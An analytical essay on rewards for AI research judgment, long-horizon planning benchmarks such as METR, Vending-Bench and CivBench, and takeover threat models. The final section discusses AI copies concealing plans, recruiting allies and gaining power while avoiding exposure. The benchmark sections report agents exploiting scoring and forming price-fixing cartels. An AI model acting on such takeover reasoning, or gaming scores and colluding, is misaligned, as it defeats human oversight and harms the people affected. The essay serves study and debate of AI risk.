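| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | A finding worth publishing | The standard of a leading conference | Both papers rejected |

A model that gets a score after each experiment can improve its results by making many sensible changes and keeping those that help. This works less well when reaching the goal requires an idea that small changes don't lead to, as it probably did in Epoch AI's test. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues set, the agents also had to decide what would count as success.

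The studies also used different models. Jaffe and Sherburn gave Opus 4.8, the main model in the rejected projects, a multiplier of 0.84, slightly below the best human attempt. So no model beat the experts in one study and failed in another. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reached the same view of the pace of improvement and added that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Repeating the two harder tests with Opus 5.5 would show how much of the difference in results comes from the age of the models and how much from the kind of task.

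### Rewards for research judgment

A developer who wanted to train research judgment directly could build a reward from experimental results, citations or reviewers' choices.

**Experimental results** are the most objective. The developer hides the result of a completed experiment, asks the model to predict it, and gives a higher reward for a closer prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill on 1,173 experiments, without training it. They divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next in the same project, so an error of 0.01 counted as 0.5 if scores typically changed by 0.02.

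Predicting that the score wouldn't change gave an average error of 0.61. A perfect forecaster would still have had an error of at least 0.21, because training is partly random. The best models had closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If Jaffe and Sherburn's trend continued, models would close 90% of it by late 2030, but developers could probably reach that level sooner by training models on this task, since AI companies run huge numbers of experiments and keep the results.

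Choosing experiments is a different skill from predicting their results. Suppose a developer used the Brier score described earlier and also let the model pick which experiments to predict. An experiment that is 95% certain to fail gives an average score of 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, while one with an even chance gives 0.25. Because lower scores are better, the model would learn to pick experiments whose results are obvious. But the obvious experiment provides only 0.29 bits of information on average, while the uncertain one provides a full bit. The developer should therefore reward the model's choices by how much information the experiments provide, and its predictions by how accurate they are.

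This reward can still favour fashionable ideas if the results come from published papers. Suppose only 20% of all experiments succeed, but researchers publish so few failures that 90% of published experiments are successes. A model trained on the published ones would learn to expect success, especially for the kinds of ideas that journals like. A company's complete internal records would avoid this problem, though they would still include only experiments that somebody thought worth running.

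*rTaste* (2026) describes a way to reduce that last problem. An agent proposes five cheap experiments and ranks them, and a separate system then attempts all five. The results show whether the experiments the agent ranked highest were in fact better. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed most of the experiments that went beyond the starting paper in a non-obvious way. Teams of agents did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent. However, three language models audited the results, so the usual doubts about model judges apply.

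Citations measure how much other researchers use a piece of work. In 2026, researchers introduced *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, which trains one model to judge ideas, using signals such as citations, and another to propose ideas likely to have a large impact. The judge predicted impact better than strong general models did. This shows that a model can learn to predict which work attracts attention, which depends on more than the work's quality.

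A reward based on citations could favour a mediocre study of a fashionable topic over a careful study of a neglected one. If 50 people work on the neglected question and 20% of them cite the careful study, it gets 10 citations. The mediocre study gets 50 if only 1% of the 5,000 researchers in its area cite it. The developer can compare papers from the same field and year, but fashions exist within fields too. Researchers also cite papers to point out their mistakes. Training on citations could make fashions stronger. If many researchers took their ideas from a model trained this way, they would write more papers on popular topics and cite one another, and those citations would become training data for the next model.

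**Reviewers' choices** are quicker to collect but noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second round would have rejected roughly half of the papers the first accepted. As with other judges, random disagreement harms training less than preferences that most reviewers share, such as a liking for positive results or familiar methods.

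In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to collect better judgments. Experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final test kept only 92 pairs of proposals on which these researchers felt strongly. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the recorded choice 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

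Even a model that agreed with the experts every time would only have learned which proposals they like, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. This matters particularly in safety research, where checking results is itself a problem, as a later section discusses. An unusual idea that most experts wrongly dismiss would earn a low reward, so expert choices bring back the human-data ceiling in a way that experimental results do not.

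### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics shows how far AI can get when the checkable part of research is separate from the rest. AI has solved hundreds of important problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem. But people had already chosen the most famous of these problems, often after generations of work had shown why they mattered.

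*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) is a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it usually required new ideas, which others then studied, simplified and taught. The medallists argue that AI companies now rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could harm mathematics.

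This is much like overoptimisation. When people solved the problems, understanding grew as well, but a system trained to find proofs can solve more problems without adding to understanding. The mathematician Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines an extreme case in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. Litt presents this as a future to avoid, not a prediction.

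Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Many mathematicians may have to work together to interpret an AI's proof, as they already do with some human proofs.

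Nguyen's point suggests that people can recover understanding from AI's proofs, at least if they want to do the work, but it doesn't show that AI can choose good questions. The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find important new fields of mathematics. AI's success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that it can surpass people at answering well-defined questions, but almost no evidence about whether training can make it better than people at choosing which questions to ask.

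### Forecasts that depend on research judgment

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research needs less of this missing skill than mathematics does. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel gives up an earlier view that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Patel now forecasts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

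Patel argues that trying endless small ideas would be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of proved conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new theories. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, which they can measure. Patel also points out that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without the ability to ask profound questions. On this view, persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas may be enough. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Many researchers were already using its central idea before 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

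Jaffe and Sherburn's results partly support this, since combining known methods was enough to beat the experts. So does a report Patel cites from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. But AI should do best on well-scoped tasks, and the rejected papers show that someone still has to turn a vague aim into one. Ideas are also harder to test at full scale, because a company can't train its largest model hundreds of times to compare them, and an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one.

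*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. The forecast depends on AI not having the same difficulty with AI research that it has with ordinary jobs.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a later median date for full automation, 2040. Erdil sees a 10 to 20% chance that within three years AI will set off a rapid feedback loop, in which better AI does better AI research with a fixed amount of computing power and data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that such a loop would last long before the improvements ran out.

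Research taste matters to this disagreement because it determines how much a company can learn from a fixed amount of computing. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's other assumptions, the chance that improving taste alone would make progress faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that skills their test doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast.

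Much depends on that second assumption. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried an economic model in which AI progress can sustain itself if AI directs all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable estimates of how much it speeds up when researchers get better. Once experiments took more than about 30% of spending, it wouldn't sustain itself at all. So if companies still need people to choose the questions, AI that is superhuman at choosing experiments could speed up research a great deal without starting the loop that Kokotajlo expects.

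## Long-horizon planning, where results come late and rarely

In principle, a developer could train an AI to run a company by rewarding it for the company's profits. As in forecasting, the reward would depend on real outcomes, so nobody would have to judge the AI's plans. But the profits might come years after the plan, and thousands of other decisions would affect them. AI systems can now complete software tasks that would take a person about a week. They do much worse on messier work, and there is no good evidence yet that they can beat experienced people at projects lasting months.

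### Why long tasks are hard to learn from

Even a modest RL run may use 40,000 *episodes*, or complete attempts at a task, but a developer who started 100 real companies and waited a year would have only 100 episodes.

The developer would also have to work out which decisions caused each result, a problem called *credit assignment*. Suppose that choosing one supplier over another raises a company's chance of making a profit from 50% to 51%. A yes-or-no result with even odds has a variance of 0.25, so the formula from the section on persuasion gives

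n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 39,200

companies with each supplier. The same companies could provide evidence about many other decisions at once, provided those decisions varied independently. But nobody can start 78,400 companies to train a model.

By the time the results came in, the world would have changed. A pricing strategy that worked last year may fail against this year's competitors. The model would be out of date too. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, it would release four new models before a one-year project finished.

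### How errors compound

Long tasks are also hard to complete, because one serious mistake can ruin everything that follows. If every step has to go right and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is the reliability of one step raised to the power of the number of steps:

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
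| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 69-step task half the time. At 99.9%, it can complete 693 steps with the same success rate. An improvement that would be hard to notice on short tasks therefore lets the system handle tasks ten times as long. Repairing mistakes works as well as avoiding them. A system that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes does as well as one that makes mistakes on 0.1% of steps.

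Real tasks don't fit this model exactly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If every step carried the same risk of failure, it would have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of them. So some long tasks contain something GPT-5 can't do, and being more careful wouldn't help it with those.

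### How much a single result teaches

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord measures feedback in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, however long the task was, and less if the result is predictable. A model that succeeds 1% of the time gets an average of 0.08 bits per attempt.

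Ord estimates that each token in pre-training provides about 3 bits of information. OpenAI's o3 probably wrote about a million tokens on a task that would take a person an hour and a half. RL on such tasks therefore provides at most one bit per million tokens, compared with about 3 million bits from pre-training.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. They measure the amount of information, not its usefulness, and knowing whether a plan worked is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's comment online. Training also uses each result to adjust every decision in the episode slightly. Over many episodes, decisions that tend to help get more credit than those that don't, so training doesn't have to find the cause of each result separately. Some systems get much more than one bit from an episode.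 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search at every move as well as from who won. This requires a way to look ahead, which is available in Go because the rules are fixed, but not in a market.

Ord attributes RL's success to its teaching narrow skills in great depth, while pre-training teaches a little about everything. If so, training on long software projects may produce excellent software agents that are no better at managing a shop. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates that a developer must increase RL computing 10,000-fold to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much computing when it answers, and predicts that such increases will soon be impractical. Models have kept improving quickly at long software tasks since then, so developers either haven't reached this limit or have found ways around it.

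### Four remedies

A developer can give *intermediate rewards* for progress, such as signing a first customer. These arrive sooner and carry more information than a single final result, but each is a proxy reward, so an agent rewarded for new customers can win them by selling at a loss. With enough practice games, intermediate rewards may be unnecessary, as they were in Generals.io.

A *learned value estimate* is a prediction of how the whole task will turn out, given the situation so far. The reward for each step is then

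estimated chance of success after the step − estimated chance before it.

Suppose the estimate gives a company a 40% chance of surviving the year, and 30% after the agent signs an expensive lease. The agent immediately loses 10 points for the lease. Over a full year, these changes add up to the final result minus the first estimate. A bad estimate during the year can't change that total, although it can give credit to the wrong decisions. But if a developer trains on the estimates without waiting for the year to end, there is no final result to correct them, and the agent could learn to make the company look healthier than it is, for example by cutting maintenance. The estimates will also be bad if the model producing them was trained on few examples of companies succeeding or failing.

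Simulators run through a year of events in hours, and companies have begun to sell them for training. In *StarSkirmish Bench*, McPheeters (2026) advertises a version of a StarCraft programming contest as an RL environment. Simulators solve the shortage of episodes, but the agent also learns whatever the simulation gets wrong.

The last remedy is to train on short tasks and hope the skill extends to long ones. The arithmetic above suggests this could help, since making fewer mistakes per step should improve results on tasks of any length. The agent trained on short programming tasks, described in the section on transfer, also completed more projects lasting several hours. But some difficulties rarely occur in short tasks. An agent that works for 20 minutes never has to notice a competitor growing by 1% a month or remember a promise it made months earlier.

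### METR's task lengths

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it expects the model to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the AI is usually several times faster. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them.

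The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that horizons were doubling about every seven months. Growth has since sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, since a 12-hour horizon doubling every 3.6 months would reach 46 hours in the seven months between the two models.

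The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always take the same amount of progress. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

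METR's test therefore has a human baseline, though a weak one for the longest tasks. Even with a good baseline, a horizon doesn't show whether AI is better than people, because people fail at long tasks too. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead looks for the task length at which a model and people do equally well. That length depends heavily on which people are compared. If well-paid experts would do twice as well on the longest tasks as the people METR tested, Claude Opus 4.5 fell behind those experts once tasks were longer than about 36 minutes.

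### A simulated business and two strategy games

Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, is closer to running a business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, setting prices, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each model's score is its average over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and ends with a single bank balance.

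The original Vending-Bench had a human baseline, and AIGazine reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking passed it. For the second version, Andon Labs instead calculated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 a year. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished first in a competitive version in August 2026, with an average of $11,182. The two amounts aren't comparable, because the competitors shared customers.

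CivBench tests planning in Civilization VI, a game in which players develop a country over hundreds of turns and can win through science, culture, religion, diplomacy or war. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes the benchmark. The agent plays through 76 text tools and sees the state of its armies or its rivals' religions only when it requests that information. In one game, it dominated trade and was close to a diplomatic victory when it discovered that French culture had been spreading for about 100 turns. It destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons on turn 305, but France still won. The account gives no human baseline. The benchmark's creator has played for over 500 hours and claims to be mediocre, but even a mediocre player's results with the same text tools would be a useful comparison.

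In StarSkirmish, a model has one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, a war game that requires running an economy and an army at once. The model can play practice games and revise its program. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) tested five programs from each of nine models. Programs from the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of their games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest programs written by people.

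This is a rough but demanding human baseline. The models' programs lost even though the models could practise against the same three opponents. But the human programmers had no one-hour limit, so the result doesn't show that people plan better with equal time. StarSkirmish also gives feedback within minutes, so it tests how well a model uses many results more than how well it performs without them.

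### What failure looks like in a transcript

**Missing a slow threat.** In the CivBench game, the agent makes sensible moves for dozens of turns but doesn't call the tool that would reveal the danger. Then it makes a burst of calls and tries one countermeasure after another. CivBench's creator calls the cause the "sensorium effect". A person looking at the screen would see a notification or movement on the map without asking for it, while the agent has to call a tool. Better tools could fix part of this problem, so the failure may be weaker evidence of poor planning than it seems.

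An agent can lose track of a goal. A long transcript doesn't fit into a model's working memory, so software replaces the older parts with a summary. In StarSkirmish, this happens at about 250,000 tokens. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent will mention it early in the transcript and never again. An agent can also neglect an instruction it still has. In another Civilization game, the agent, playing as India, had standing instructions to track religion, but it built up its science while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns.

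A model can also replace its goal with an easier one. Three of the StarSkirmish models rarely or never practised against strong opponents, and the amount of such practice was the best predictor of a model's score. The best models started playing strong opponents while they were still losing to them. A long run of practice wins in a weak model's transcript may therefore mean that its opponents are too easy.

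On a software task, an agent may exploit the scoring by reading the marking program or writing code that returns the expected answers without computing them. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then check. In a business simulation, evidence of this is in the agents' emails. When competing agents in Vending-Bench discovered that they shared a street, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. The score depends only on the final balance, whereas a real company that fixed prices could be taken to court.

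### From software tasks to companies and campaigns

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and require no knowledge of earlier conversations or colleagues. Horizons also vary greatly between fields. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen.

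Figures from inside AI companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its agents do on tasks that its researchers give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. So the 50% horizon on this work is probably a few hours, not a week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, and finds that extrapolations of METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

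Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Assuming a constant risk of error per step, this would make its horizon 3.7 times shorter. To explain a 33-fold gap on their own, impossible tasks would have to make up almost 20% of the total. Unless researchers give their agents a great many impossible tasks, most of the gap probably comes from the messiness of the work.

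At METR's current doubling rate, a 33-fold gap would close in about 18 months. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, which suggests that messy work may be just a few doublings behind. Naam argues that messy work isn't catching up, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, but the growth of that internal horizon is the right thing to measure.

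METR's newest tasks also test judgment more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. But the best models are improving at this skill too, having gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

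Success on longer software tasks is therefore good evidence that AI makes fewer uncorrected mistakes and can keep a large piece of work consistent. A manager needs both abilities. But programmers can run their code after every change, while a manager who enters the wrong market may not find out for two years, so improvement on software tasks is little evidence that AI is getting better at decisions like that one.

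Tests in real businesses are still small. Andon Labs has had AI agents manage physical shops, and one called Mona made sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, but there was no matching shop with a human manager, so this doesn't show how well Mona did the job. A political campaign would be even harder to learn from. An AI might choose the wrong message in spring and still complete every week-long task in the campaign, from analysing polls to planning advertisements. It would get one result, in November, and the next election would have different candidates.

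## Whether an AI takeover needs superhuman skill that cannot be checked

Nobody has ever taken over the world, so an AI that tried would have no earlier results to learn from. If training can't take AI past human level at persuasion, strategy and long-term planning, that limit might therefore protect people from losing control of AI. But it would protect them much less if large numbers of fast AIs could take over with human-level judgment and excellent programming.

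Paul Christiano describes a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth, as people do now. He says anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

### Why judgment might matter most

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task. They compare it to a beginner playing against a strong chess program. The beginner can easily predict that the program will win, even without being able to predict its moves.

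The chess comparison shows why superior strategy would be decisive, but it assumes that AI can become that much better than people at real-world strategy. Chess programs surpassed people by playing millions of practice games with fixed rules. A takeover has no fixed rules, and an AI could not practice one millions of times.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Cold Takes by the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, summarises an older version of the argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagines an AI that can improve AI, hack computers, make money and develop weapons. It can also manipulate people, make better plans than they could imagine, and avoid any takeover attempt that they might detect and stop. Developers can quickly check much of the first set of skills. Manipulation and planning cannot be checked automatically, yet the other skills may be of little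 use without them, because an AI that can break into any computer still has to judge when to act, whom to trust and what people will notice.

The AI also couldn't learn to take over through repeated attempts, the way a program can retry a test it fails. A failed takeover would alert people, who would probably shut the system down.

Christiano doubts that lack of practice would hold AI back for long. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it. Results from games partly support him. Programs have learned to bluff without any human examples, but they practised in exact simulators, which don't exist for world politics.

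If Christiano is wrong about this, and AI judgment cannot be trained past human level, that limit would offer real protection against a single AI. The AI would face opponents as shrewd as itself who already controlled the police, the power supply and the computers it ran on.

### Many copies at human skill

Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat humanity without being more capable than people. He asks readers to assume that AI systems with human-like skills have decided to cooperate against humanity, and leaves why they would do so for later essays.

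Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run many copies. Karnofsky estimates that these computers could run several hundred million copies for a year, based on a report by Ajeya Cotra and the assumption that human-level AI arrives around 2036. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

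Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks most people would find that alarming even if nobody there were a genius.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one uses. Suppose a model was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computing as writing one, so the computing used for training could produce about 90 trillion tokens. According to Ord's estimate in the previous section, o3 wrote about a million tokens to do an hour and a half of human work. At that rate, a 2,000-hour working year takes 1.3 billion tokens, and the training computing would be enough for only about 70,000 working years.

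A total of 70,000 is comparable to the workforce of a large company rather than a nation. But companies own more computing power than one training run uses, and the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen quickly. If computing power and efficiency together improved a thousandfold, the total would reach 70 million. Karnofsky's argument therefore may not apply to the first human-level systems, but it could apply to their successors a few years later.

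### What adds up across copies

Whether numbers can replace exceptional skill depends on the task. Compare one brilliant agent with a million copies of an average one.

On tasks that divide into independent parts, many copies of an AI can do far more than one faster agent. If each copy searches a different program for security flaws, a million copies search a million programs at once. An agent that worked 1,000 times as fast as one copy would do only a thousandth as much as the million copies.

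Copies also do well when one success is enough and a verifier can find it. If each of a million copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a theorem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%, much better than a single brilliant agent with a 10% chance.

Without a verifier, the copies have to choose one plan from a million using their own judgment. Suppose the quality of their plans follows a bell curve, and r is the correlation between a plan's rating and its real quality. On average, the quality of the top-rated plan is then r times the quality of the best plan. The table gives the result in standard deviations above the average plan:

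| Correlation between rating and quality | Top-rated of 1,000 plans | Top-rated of 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect judgment) | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0 (no judgment) | 0 | 0 |

If the brilliant agent's typical plan is 3 standard deviations above average, a million copies can beat it only if their ratings of plans correlate with quality at above about 0.6. With a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand times as many copies would add very little. The calculation assumes that the copies' plans are independent, but copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, which would reduce the benefit further. The generation-verification gap therefore matters here too, because copies help with planning only as far as they can recognise a good plan.

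Some work can't be divided among copies. If a project takes one agent 100 days, and 10 of those days are steps that must be done in order, a million copies still need about 10 days. Thinking faster shortens only the part of those 10 days spent thinking. If 5 of them are spent waiting for a physical experiment, copies that think ten times as fast finish in 5.5 days.

A plot is harder to keep secret when more copies are involved. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing it, a plot among a million copies stays secret 37% of the time, and a plot among ten million almost never does. A few revelations might not stop the plot, because people could dismiss them as malfunctions. But a conspiracy of average agents needs either extraordinarily reliable agents or people who aren't paying attention.

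### Routes that rely on checkable skills

Copies of an AI can accumulate money, computer access and technical research, and of these, computer access and AI research can be checked fastest. Running a program meant to break into a system shows whether it works. In AI research, models already choose experiments more efficiently than experts when a program scores each attempt. An AI could begin a takeover with these skills and leave the harder ones until it was in a stronger position.

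AI research is the most important of these skills, because it could produce a better AI. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* argues that once AI systems supply large amounts of new mental labour, the incentive to have them improve themselves will be too strong to resist. Christiano's main short-term worry is also that companies are automating AI development. On this view, an AI could start without superhuman judgment, as long as it is good enough at programming and experiments to build a successor that has it.

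However, a successor would face the same shortage of feedback. If AI can't surpass people at strategy because nobody can score strategies accurately, faster AI research won't automatically supply the scores. This route to superhuman judgment depends on the researchers making at least one of three plausible discoveries: a method that learns from far fewer results, a better simulator, or a way to transfer more skill from checkable tasks.

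Karnofsky's routes don't need such a successor. In the most ordinary route, people put AI systems in charge of much of the economy, and perhaps of robots and weapons, because it is profitable. The systems behave well until they can act together. They would also need computers that people couldn't switch off, which they might get by recruiting human allies or by hiding what they were doing on a company's own machines. Because people hand over most of the power voluntarily, the systems need patience and concealment more than brilliant strategy.

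### How much persuasion would be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could gain power through people even if it were only slightly more persuasive than the best human. The AI would support several ambitious people, put more effort into those who made progress, and help one of them take over a country. Dictators have gained enough power to command a nation's factories and weapons programmes, so an AI wouldn't need abilities that no human has ever had.

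The essay came out of a debate with a friend who thinks there is something like an efficient market for power. On this view, people notice strange events and adapt, unlike software, which stays vulnerable until someone fixes it. If there were an easy way to gain power, others would already have used it, and their rivals would have learned to resist it. Successful dictators, the argument goes, were mostly lucky to live in unstable times.

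The essay replies that luck matters less to someone who can wait, destabilise a society, and back many candidates at once. If each candidate has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 candidates give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

This leaves out the cost of failure. Suppose the AI backs candidates one after another, and each failure has a 5% chance of exposing the whole scheme. Even with an unlimited supply of candidates, the chance of success before exposure is

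0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.17.

If only 1% of failures led to exposure, the AI's chance of succeeding before being exposed would be about 50%. That chance depends on how often a candidate succeeds compared with how often a failure exposes the AI. The friend's point about people adapting concerns the second rate.

The evidence that AI can recruit people is mixed. The essay cites people with "AI psychosis" who have harmed their own lives while acting on behalf of a chatbot persona. These cases show that some people are easy to influence, but the essay acknowledges that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. As described earlier, AI is already more persuasive than experts in typed conversations, but its advantage comes mostly from speed, the stakes are low, and the effects largely fade within months. An ally in a takeover would have to stay loyal for much longer and accept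 much greater risks.

The essay suggests that persuading the head of an AI company might be enough for a takeover, since so many people use such a company's models and let them write code. The AI would need to succeed only once, but colleagues, lawyers and rival companies would have reasons to object.

One commenter asks what the AI would do with its power if it still needed people to run power stations and factories. Another replies that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up robot production, and take over once it no longer needed people. That answer is coherent, but such a takeover would be slow and visible in its early stages, and the AI would have to keep its allies throughout.

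### Why people might stay in control

The AI researcher Katja Grace questions whether intelligence is what gives people power. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares a Stone Age genius with an average American today. The genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from accumulated knowledge and the ability to cooperate. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, still took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

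This is a strong objection to the idea that a single AI, somewhat cleverer than any person, would quickly take over through its own inventions. It is much weaker against Karnofsky's argument, because hundreds of millions of cooperating AI systems would be more like a society than a lone genius. Grace expects AI to be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. She thinks the outcome probably depends on how much mental work AI systems do in total, and how much of it they direct towards gaining power. They would probably fail if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, and would probably succeed if they matched a million human civilisations.

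Grace also points out that people gain power with the help of money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for trustworthiness, which AI systems may lack. A company's AI doesn't keep what it earns, for example. Among people, intelligence seems to bring only a moderate advantage. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those with an average IQ.

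One objection is that people differ too little in intelligence for the income figures to be good evidence about AI. Grace answers that human abilities vary widely on many tasks. In chess, for example, the gap between the best and worst players may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random. But the income figures come from a society in which everyone can own property and hire help. They don't show what would happen if companies gave AI systems control of bank accounts and factories, as Karnofsky expects them to.

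Grace doubts that AI would have a large advantage over people who use AI tools, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer. An AI that looks for security flaws would face defenders with similar software. Competing companies and governments might also use their own AI systems to stop one that tried to seize power. Karnofsky replies that this balance fails if the AI systems have more in common with one another than with their owners. So the disagreement is partly about whether at least some powerful systems will remain trustworthy. If every company trains its models in similar ways, a flaw in the method could affect all of the models.

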